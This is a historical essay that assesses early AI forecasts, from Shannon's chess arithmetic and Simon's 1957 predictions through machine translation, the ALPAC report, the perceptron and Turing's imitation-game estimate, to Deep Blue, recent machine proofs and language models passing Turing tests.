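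Shannon, who counted about 30 legal moves a turn, calculated that there are about 10^120 possible chess games of ordinary length. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A chess program therefore has to stop somewhere and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. The program then works backwards from these estimates and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always chooses the most damaging reply. Looking three moves ahead for each side still meant examining about a billion positions. At one position per microsecond, which Shannon called very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes over each move and still play weakly.

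People examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, and Shannon reports one case in which the master considered 44 positions. Shannon proposed a program that would follow only selected moves, especially checks and captures, which leave the opponent few good replies. He recognized that a crude selection rule could discard a very strong move because it seemed to throw away a piece. Fifteen years later, Dreyfus observed that every known rule of thumb for chess either excluded some possibly good moves or risked explosive growth in the number of lines to examine.

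Another technique, alpha-beta pruning, discards moves without this risk. Suppose a program has found one safe move and, while examining a second, finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can ignore all the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. If the program examines the best moves first, a search of eight half-moves shrinks from 2 trillion lines to about 3 million. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work.

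In a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, McCarthy wrote that people prune this way when they play, but that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers did not notice it. He concluded that people are not very good at identifying their own rules of thumb, which was awkward for researchers who hoped to find the rules of thought by asking people to think aloud.

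The arithmetic also helps explain why draughts programs succeeded first. Papert took 7 as a plausible number of legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess. At those rates, there are fewer than 6 million possible lines of eight half-moves in draughts and more than 650 billion in chess. The difference is large, but it is still one of degree, as Papert had insisted. Even Dreyfus, who put the two games in separate classes, allowed that the difference between the classes "need not be absolute".

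### From Los Alamos to Levy's bet

In a 1955 survey of computer chess, Newell called the mechanisms he proposed so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. By the time of Simon's talk in November 1957, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board, and an IBM program had played what Newell, Shaw and Simon called two "passable amateur games". This was weak evidence for Simon's forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1967. Hans Berliner, an expert player who later wrote chess programs, recalled laughing when he read about Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, because he saw nothing like the play needed to reach even master level.

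At least one other person shared Simon's view that ten years might be enough for a strong chess program. On 15 November 1957, the day after Simon's talk, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) described a friend's forecast that a machine would easily beat the columnist in ten years.

Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. They had not finished debugging it, so the defeat showed little about what their approach could achieve, but the program already had a reputation for playing better than it did. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had told philosophers in New York that chess machines would answer a master's moves with textbook ones up to some point in the middle game. Simon later announced a program that found winning combinations as difficult as any on record. Dreyfus pointed out that it dealt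 only with attacks in which the player keeps giving check. A player in check has very few legal moves, so the explosion in possible lines of play barely occurs in these problems, hard as they are.

Greenblatt's program at MIT, Mac Hack, was much stronger. Papert arranged a game between it and Dreyfus in 1967, and Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with no comment except a line from Dreyfus's 1965 paper saying that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

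Dreyfus's sentence reads as a statement about 1965, but he had also written that the boundary was near, and Papert used Mac Hack to press him on this. Either the program was a significant advance and Dreyfus had misjudged where the boundary lay, or it was not, because it couldn't beat a champion, and "near" left room for machines that played better than most people. Papert had the better of this exchange, since the game showed that computer chess had not stagnated. But Simon had expected a computer to be world champion by the year the game was played, and Mac Hack was about as good as an ordinary club player.

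The following year David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet McCarthy and Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert and others later joined the bet against him. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, and won the match by three and a half points to one and a half, losing one game. He made a better forecast than some of the most distinguished people in the field by judging one specific skill over a fixed period, and he never claimed that machines could not play well. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match.

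Chess programs kept improving. ChessBase, which publishes chess software, puts their ratings at roughly 1400 in 1970 and almost 4000 today, on a scale where the best human players reach about 2800. Some experts underestimated this progress. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, answered "Ridiculous!" when asked whether a computer would one day hold his title, and said that he would never lose to a machine.

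### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, had started on an earlier machine partly to find out what would happen if an existing kind of chess computer were made about a thousand times faster. Hsu (1999) wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that 480 custom chips supplied most of Deep Blue's computing power.

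Each of Deep Blue's chips could generate legal moves, search through them and evaluate the resulting positions. Design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, give the machine's average speed as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, it could search 36 billion positions in three minutes, a typical allowance for one move. Without pruning, this would cover not quite seven half-moves. Alpha-beta pruning can at best nearly double the depth, and Deep Blue followed some lines further still. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list these search extensions among the reasons for its success, along with a complex formula for evaluating positions and a database of grandmasters' games. According to the slides, the designers wanted the evaluation to include every factor that chess books use to judge a position.

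In 1950 Shannon advised programmers not to design a chess machine's strategy "in our own image". He reasoned that computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so they should calculate more than people do. Simon and Newell had hoped for a program that chose its moves as people do. Berliner recalled that Simon still cheered for the computers, even though Deep Blue did not play that way.

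Deep Blue's knowledge and most of its hardware were useful only for chess. Its chips generated chess moves, and its formula for scoring positions weighed rooks and pawns. It could not have drafted a sick-leave policy, Simon's example of an executive's problem, because that task has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result. McCarthy observed that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate even for go, another board game, which offers far more moves each turn and has no simple equivalent of counting the pieces.

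In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to choose moves and evaluate positions, became the first program to beat one of the world's best go players in a match. A year later its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, go and Japanese chess by a single method, starting from the rules and playing against itself. AlphaZero came closer to the transfer the optimists had hoped for, but it was still confined to games with exact rules.

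### Theorems proved by machine

The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of its 52 theorems by heuristic search. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes by following a systematic procedure suited to elementary logic. Dreyfus stressed that it used no heuristics. As later happened in chess, a machine did better without the process that the optimists had taken to be the core of human problem solving.

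Early admirers also overrated what the programs had proved. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that Gelernter's geometry program had discovered a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof was of one of the first theorems in Euclid, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus found that the proof was usually attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

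A computer first helped to prove a famous new theorem in 1976. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. Some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that nobody could check by hand, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist, completed a version in which a program verified every logical step. Simon had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem. This theorem was important, but the conjecture was more than a century old and people had planned the proof.

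A proof from 1996 fits the wording better. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory ran a program called EQP on a question that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s, whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. After searching for about eight days, the program found a proof that they are, and it was short enough for people to check. The program found the argument itself, but a person had posed the question and the theorem mattered mainly to specialists.

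Results came much faster in 2025, though some were easier for outsiders to check than others. In May Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. In July Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI chose former medallists to grade its own. Neither model proved a new theorem, since the problems already had solutions.

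In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found solutions that were already published. In January 2026 AI systems did produce an apparently new proof for one of Erdős's problems, number 728, with little human help. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians who examined the proof accepted it, though few would call the theorem important.

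A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof follows from its definitions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is new and important. If a machine's own proof of a major open problem passed all these tests, few people could deny that a computer had proved an important new theorem.

### Scoring the four predictions

Simon predicted that critics would find aesthetic value in a computer's music. He based this forecast partly on the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, which he believed composed using the counterpoint of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century Italian composer. The best early candidate for fulfilling the forecast is a program by the American composer David Cope that imitated the styles of composers whose scores he had given it. At a concert at the University of Oregon in 1997, the audience heard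 one piece by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by a professor of music. Most listeners took the program's piece for the Bach and the professor's for the computer's. But they were judging resemblance to Bach, not aesthetic value. Cope had also chosen which composers the program imitated and which of its pieces to present.

The psychological prediction is the hardest to assess. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces Newell's work from the Logic Theorist to Soar, a program that served as a general theory of cognition. Many other psychologists began to describe memory and attention as the storage and processing of information, especially from the 1970s. But few of their theories were programs, and large parts of psychology, such as the study of personality, developed without programs. Simon also allowed for theories that were "qualitative statements about the characteristics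 of computer programs". A generous judge could apply that phrase to almost any theory that describes the mind as processing information.

| Prediction | Due | Arguably met | Room for dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World chess champion | November 1967 | May 1997 | Little: Deep Blue beat the champion in a match, though it never held the title |
| Important new theorem | November 1967 | 1976 or 1996 | Considerable: people planned the 1976 proof, and the 1996 theorem mattered mainly to specialists |
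| Music of aesthetic value | November 1967 | About 1997 | Considerable: the evidence comes from listeners comparing styles, and a composer selected the pieces |
| Most psychological theories as programs | November 1967 | In part, from the 1970s | Great: "most" was never true of actual programs, but the alternative wording is very loose |

None of the four predictions came true on time, and the easiest to judge took four times as long as Simon had allowed. When Berliner discussed the chess prediction with him in later years, Simon always said that such forecasts were important because they galvanized a field towards its goals. That may be a good reason to announce a goal, but in the 1957 text that Conversable Economist reproduces, Simon based the predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", so it is fair to judge them as estimates.

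### What each side could claim

The optimists could fairly claim that machines would eventually succeed at chess and theorem proving, and that a task may not require the insight people bring to it. Dreyfus thought the prospects for chess on a digital computer were small, but Deep Blue later beat the best player in the world mainly by calculating. Papert had already argued in 1968 that the great scientific value of Samuel's draughts program was to show that a very simple procedure can sometimes match the intuitive human mind.

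But this success undermined the inference from chess to general intelligence. If a machine can play championship chess without thinking as people do, a champion program is no evidence that its designers have discovered how people think. The critics of method could therefore claim to have been right about the inference, even where they had wrongly predicted how well computers would play. Deep Blue only played chess, and IBM retired it after it beat the world champion in 1997. Someone in 1957 who knew only that a computer would win that match might have expected AGI to follow soon afterwards.

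Success at a hard intellectual task can be evidence of general ability, and the critics could not rule that out. It is stronger evidence when the same system can also do very different tasks without being rebuilt, which neither Deep Blue nor EQP could do. The language models that solved Olympiad problems in 2025 belong to a family of systems that also translate, write programs and hold conversations. Their mathematics is therefore better evidence of breadth than Deep Blue's chess was, although a proof does not show how well the system that produced it would do the rest of the work that people do.

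## Whether a machine could be given enough knowledge and computing power

A chess program needs no facts beyond the rules, which fit on a page, but a translator needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, most of which nobody has ever written down. The optimists and their critics therefore also disagreed about whether anyone could give a machine enough knowledge for ordinary intellectual work, and whether computers would become large and fast enough to use it. Translation was the first serious test, because the American government wanted Russian documents in English and would pay for research.

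### A demonstration in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations almost at once. One translation was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* reported the event on its front page. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the system worked. IBM had built it with linguists from Georgetown University, and it had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and only six rules.

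The dictionary gave each Russian item at most two English equivalents, along with code numbers specifying where the program should look before choosing. For example, the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" share the stem "ugl-", so the program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Another rule reversed two words, so that "gyeneral mayor" became "major general". No rule used anything beyond the neighbouring words, and the program had no categories for nouns or verbs.

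Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three, years". According to the Jamestown Post (1954), he also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book at one end and take out an English one at the other. Other newspapers said he thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins doesn't know whether those were his own words.

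Rival researchers suspected that the 1954 demonstration was a trick. Hutchins finds that the program did translate the chemistry sentences, most of the sixty or so, using rules that would have worked on other sentences with the same pattern. About twenty sentences on other subjects, which the reporters liked best, depended on dictionary entries and codes made for the demonstration. None of the sentences was a negative or a question. A writer at the time compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. But when the Georgetown researchers finally got a large grant in 1956, they studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

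### Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that researchers were pursuing a goal they would not reach in the foreseeable future. His evidence was "The box was in the pen", the sentence about a child's toy box that Dreyfus later borrowed. He used it to challenge an argument by Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had reasoned that an ambiguous word becomes clear once one can see enough of the words on either side.

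Bar-Hillel agreed that the surrounding text could help, but only readers who already know how big toy boxes and pens are. A computer could store the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still lack this knowledge. Lists of words that tend to occur together would not help much either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but a French translator would use "plume", the word for a writing pen, only in the first.

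Whenever he presented this argument, his colleagues asked why nobody could put the missing knowledge into the machine. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and that this was "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

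The chairs are a poor example for his purpose, as he half admitted. People work out those facts when they need them rather than storing them, and a program can do the same from one stored number and some arithmetic, so a finite stock of facts can yield infinitely many. His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the right inference in the circumstances where a person would. This supports the claim that nobody in 1960 knew how to do it, but not his stronger claim that no "imaginable" program could work out the meaning of "pen".

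Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. In the same passage he said that the field was at an impasse and was unlikely to get out of it without "a radical change in the whole approach". His criticism of the field's methods has held up, but his pessimistic forecast has not.

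He advised researchers to plan for a partnership between machine and editor. He did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, somebody would have to check the machine's output.

Bar-Hillel also used numbers to support his complaint that early successes had misled his colleagues. A Russian sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible translations, counting every combination of meanings. A program that cuts these to about eighty still leaves four or five words ambiguous, though it seems to have done almost all the work. He used a borrowed name, the "80% fallacy", for the mistake of thinking such a program nearly complete. He thought the last fifth would take many times the effort of the rest, and that a few percent could never be done.

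### What the ALPAC report found

In 1964 three American agencies that funded translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), with Pierce as chairman. Its report (ALPAC, 1966) defined machine translation as producing useful target text from source text without human translation or editing. The committee found that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect".

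The 1966 report *Language and Machines* cited tests in which people read the same Russian documents in different translations. In physics, readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output reduced the loss of comprehension from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, the edited output took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

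The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of an article about space biology. The Russian for "guinea pig" literally means "sea piglet". One program produced "sea SVINKI", leaving the second word untranslated, and another produced "maritime piglets". A third often listed alternative translations instead of choosing one, as in "radiation belts/regions/flanges of earth/land/soil".

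Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the committee was right to be sceptical about the quality of the translations but unfair in some of its comparisons. It remarked that sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable than these samples, but IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 system for those sentences alone, and two of the four later systems were still experimental. The often repeated figure of $20 million for ten years of research includes money for other things, and Hutchins puts American spending on translation research nearer $12 or $13 million.

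ALPAC did not call machine translation impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come "some day" but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would acquire the necessary knowledge. He wrote elsewhere that the work had met a "semantic barrier", since a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and this judgment has held up better than most from the period. Pierce added in a covering letter, quoted by Hutchins, that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appear only when the grammar, dictionary and collection of texts exceed a certain size.

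### Sixty programmers or one child

Turing had already thought about how much knowledge a machine would need. In 1950 he believed that by about 2000 people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

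Turing predicted that interrogators would identify the machine correctly at most 70% of the time, so it would win at least three games in ten. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later writers often treat this prediction as the pass mark for intelligence.

Turing based his figure of a billion digits on rough estimates. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. He favoured the lower end and thought that only a small part of this capacity served the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion digits. He believed that engineers could already build a store of ten million digits and that computers probably did not need to be any faster.

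The difficulty was filling the store. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his rate every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits if, as he pointed out, none of their work was thrown away. He thought a faster method was desirable.

Turing's method was the "child machine" he had used to answer Lovelace. He imagined a child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

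Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child program at the first attempt, so he suggested trying one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who notices a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He thought the machine would not need legs or eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that a pupil can learn as long as they and their teacher can communicate in both directions.

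### The perceptron

The best-known early learning machine was the perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In July 1958 the United States Navy, which funded the work, showed reporters a version simulated on an IBM 704. The simulation could tell left from right after fifty attempts.

A simple perceptron learns from examples to sort pictures into two kinds, without anyone specifying what distinguishes them. Each of its units responds to some part of a picture. The machine multiplies each unit's signal by a number, called its weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and the other if it doesn't. When the answer is wrong, a fixed rule adjusts the weights of the active units to move the total toward the right answer. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this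 procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

For many tasks, no set of weights makes a perceptron give the right answers. Suppose it has to output "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on. Each light alone must push the total past the threshold. With both on, the total is higher still, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes". In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that machines of this general kind had limits on harder tasks. Adding layers of units between the input and the output solves the two-light problem, but a practical way to train those layers became widely known only in the 1980s.

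The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The first real perceptron would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. Later ones would recognize people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language into another. Telephones now translate speech nearly instantly, using networks of many layers that learn by adjusting weights, so pursuing machines that learn was a good decision. But the press claims were unreasonable in 1958, because the only evidence for them was a machine that could tell left from right.

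### How Turing's forecast fared

In 2000 the entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, fell far short of the figure Turing had forecast. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges in London that it was human. This met the forecast, taken literally, 14 years late, but the program was presented as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to overlook its ignorance and poor English.

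Better evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. In each game, a questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

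| Machine | Questioner chose the machine | Questioner was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Questioners took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human significantly more often than they chose the actual human, a much stronger result than Turing predicted. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 kept questioners' overall accuracy below his 70%, though the students alone scored slightly above that against them. His figure is rather easy to meet, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants by winning 27% of its games.

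Part of the reason is what people asked. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of the games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questioners were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. They also did well when they picked as human the witness who didn't know something any AI should know. Turing had foreseen that a machine could reveal itself by being too capable, and he had his imaginary witness take half a minute to get a sum wrong.

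Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, calls such claims of success premature. Temtsin followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible and set no time limit, and only one participant took the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which may explain why machines do better in shorter tests. However, Temtsin used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the model or the time allowed mattered more. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that results of this kind show only that developers can optimise a system for a very simple version of the test, at which people do not perform well.

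These are good reasons not to announce that machines have passed *the* Turing test, but they hardly affect the forecast, which specified an average questioner and five minutes of questioning. It came true, probably about 20 or 25 years late. In 1952 Turing estimated that machines would need at least a hundred years to pass a test with no restrictions, a period that ends in 2052.

### Guesses about hardware and cost

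Turing expected storage to be the main requirement for playing the imitation game, and he thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits. Ordinary desktop computers had that much by about 2000, but none could play the game well. Llama 3.1, which could play it well in 2025, has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 binary digits each, the weights take up about 6,500 times Turing's estimate.

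| Store | Binary digits |
| --- | --- |
| IBM 701, the fast store used for the 1954 translations | 73,728 |
| Manchester computer, 1950 | About 165,000 |
| Turing's guess for the imitation game | 1 billion |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, by Turing's estimate | 2 billion |
| Llama 3.1, largest version, 2024 | About 6.5 trillion |

The method that worked used more storage than Turing would have thought reasonable. A smaller model might also have fooled the questioners, and somebody may find a method that needs only a billion digits, but nobody has demonstrated one.

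He was further off about speed, as were some of the optimists who followed him. The Dartmouth group had blamed programming more than slow computers, and Minsky had bet that the IBM 704 would "eventually" read handwriting faster than people. A 704 could do about 12,000 additions a second, and it multiplied more slowly. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a successful network for reading handwritten digits that needs about 340,000 multiplications per digit. A 704 would have taken more than a minute to read each one. A cleverer program could still win Minsky the bet, but he would have lost it with this method.

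The gap is enormous for a language model. Llama 3.1 does roughly 800 billion operations for each word or part of a word that it produces, which would take a 704 about two years. Meta, its developer, reports that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would have taken the 704 about 100 trillion years. On this evidence, Papert was right to suspect that size was part of the problem. But he was defending programs of a different kind, and nobody has shown that bigger machines would have made those programs succeed.

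The sceptics' hardware argument was correct about the parts then available. According to one claim from 1954, a brain made of vacuum tubes would overfill the Empire State Building. The ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes in cabinets 100 feet long, 8 feet high and 3 feet deep. Shannon estimated that the brain has ten billion cells. At the ENIAC's density, one tube for each cell would fill the building more than thirty times. Transistors made the argument obsolete. A leading AI chip now has about 200 billion of them, although each does much less than a nerve cell.

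IBM rented out the 701 for $15,000 a month and later sold it for $500,000, according to Hutchins. Good guessed that the machine that would set off his intelligence explosion would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost close to $500 million.

Good's estimate is less close to the cost of Grok 4 once inflation is included, because a dollar in the early 1960s bought about ten times as much as it does now. In today's money his range is roughly $500 million to $50 billion, and Grok 4 falls at the bottom of it. The figure for Grok 4 also leaves out much of what it takes to develop such a model, such as years of earlier research. And Grok 4 could not design far better machines by itself, as the machine Good described could. Still, he was guessing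 the price of something that nobody knew how to build, and his order of magnitude looks sensible sixty years later, though his date of 1978 does not.

### What machines learned from text

At least one group tried to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia by hand. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts as statements in logic. Over the following decades they wrote tens of millions of these statements. By some estimates this took about 2,000 person-years, not far short of the 3,000 Turing calculated for his sixty programmers. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never came close to holding an ordinary conversation.

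Systems that learn from text got much further. Researchers first gave translation programs large collections of documents with their human translations, and the programs estimated which renderings were likely. Bar-Hillel (1960) had criticized "the overestimation of statistics" in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, so he was arguing against an early form of the approach that eventually worked. Modern language models start with an even simpler task, adjusting their weights to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. People often write about toys in playpens and ink in pens, and a model that has learned such regularities predicts better. Training therefore gives the model much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel said a machine could not have, without anyone listing the facts.

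This makes Weaver's argument more plausible, though for a reason he didn't give. The words around "pen" are still not enough by themselves, but a machine already trained on trillions of other words can often use them to work out which meaning is intended.

Researchers have tested this directly with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to decide what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The reader has to know about relative sizes, as with the box and the pen. By 2019 several language models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

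Translating rare meanings correctly took longer. In 2022 Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues gave translation systems English sentences containing ambiguous words and found that they strongly favoured the most common meaning. Bar-Hillel had warned of a very similar mistake when he wrote that a word in a chemical paper would nearly always have one rendering, and that in the exceptional case the machine would produce a sentence that was "meaningful but wrong". In 2023 Vivek Iyer and colleagues found that large language models, suitably prompted or trained, matched or beat specialised translation systems on such sentences in four of five language pairs. Both studies used models much weaker than those of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current systems still fail.

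Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong to claim that no imaginable program could interpret his sentence correctly and to dismiss the encyclopedia as a fantasy. His prediction about the last few percent has held up better. Publishers and courts still employ people to check important translations, because even a system that is nearly always right can make mistakes without any sign of them.

Some critics hold that a system trained only on text cannot understand any of it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It does well at small talk, but then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some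 sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus will have nothing useful to offer, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

They illustrated the point with GPT-2, a model from 2019, which gave useless advice about the bear. Later models give sensible advice, so the testable part of the argument has mostly failed. Many newer models have also learned from pictures and sound. The claim that newer models still do not understand what they write may be true, but, like Emmet's remark about consciousness, it is now hard to test.

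A second criticism, which is easier to measure, is that Turing was wrong to suppose that a machine's education would take about as much work as a child's. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion words and parts of words, roughly 150,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a child has heard by thirteen. Engineers have so far used this extra text to make up for whatever the child brings to learning, but the model still lacks practical skills that a child picks up without being taught.

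## The errors the two camps shared

In the 1950s few people expected the skills a child picks up without being taught to be the hard ones for a machine. Optimists and pessimists argued mostly about the accomplishments of clever adults. This oversight is the best known of several mistakes the two camps may have shared, although some were less evenly shared than they appear.

### Judging tasks by how hard people find them

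Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto, and the optimists offered chess and logic as evidence. Both camps assumed that the tasks hardest for people would also be hardest for machines. If so, a program that could do what only clever people do ought to manage everything else easily.

Some researchers showed this assumption when they underestimated how hard it would be to make computers see. In July 1966 Papert drew up a plan for MIT's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. The program was meant to divide a picture into objects and background, and eventually to name the objects. More than forty years passed before computers could reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs.

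Armstrong and colleagues think the assumption was natural in 1955, because computers were already doing long calculations that had previously required highly skilled people, and nobody had particular reason to suspect that analysing an English sentence would be harder. They also think everyday words misled the Dartmouth group. Its members understood informally what a word such as "language" meant and could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, so they supposed they could capture the rest.

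*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) offers a more general explanation. People judge how hard a task is partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest, and walking looks easy because nearly everyone can cross a room.

Most people in both camps made this mistake, but there were exceptions. Shannon and Pierce listed pattern recognition among the things computers did badly, and Good believed the main problem was to match a small lizard. Jefferson doubted that a mechanical tortoise could satisfy another tortoise. Turing ended his 1950 paper unsure whether to start with chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he recommended trying both.

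### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) called the result a shock. Programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well and as fast as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely. The contrast remained in 1991, when computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable.

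People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after a passage in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. By the mid-1960s, some researchers already believed that reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that recognition, which people share with other animals, was very hard.

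Moravec attributed the contrast to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. We hardly notice these skills because everybody has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on his account people are rather bad at it, but nothing else could do it better until computers arrived.

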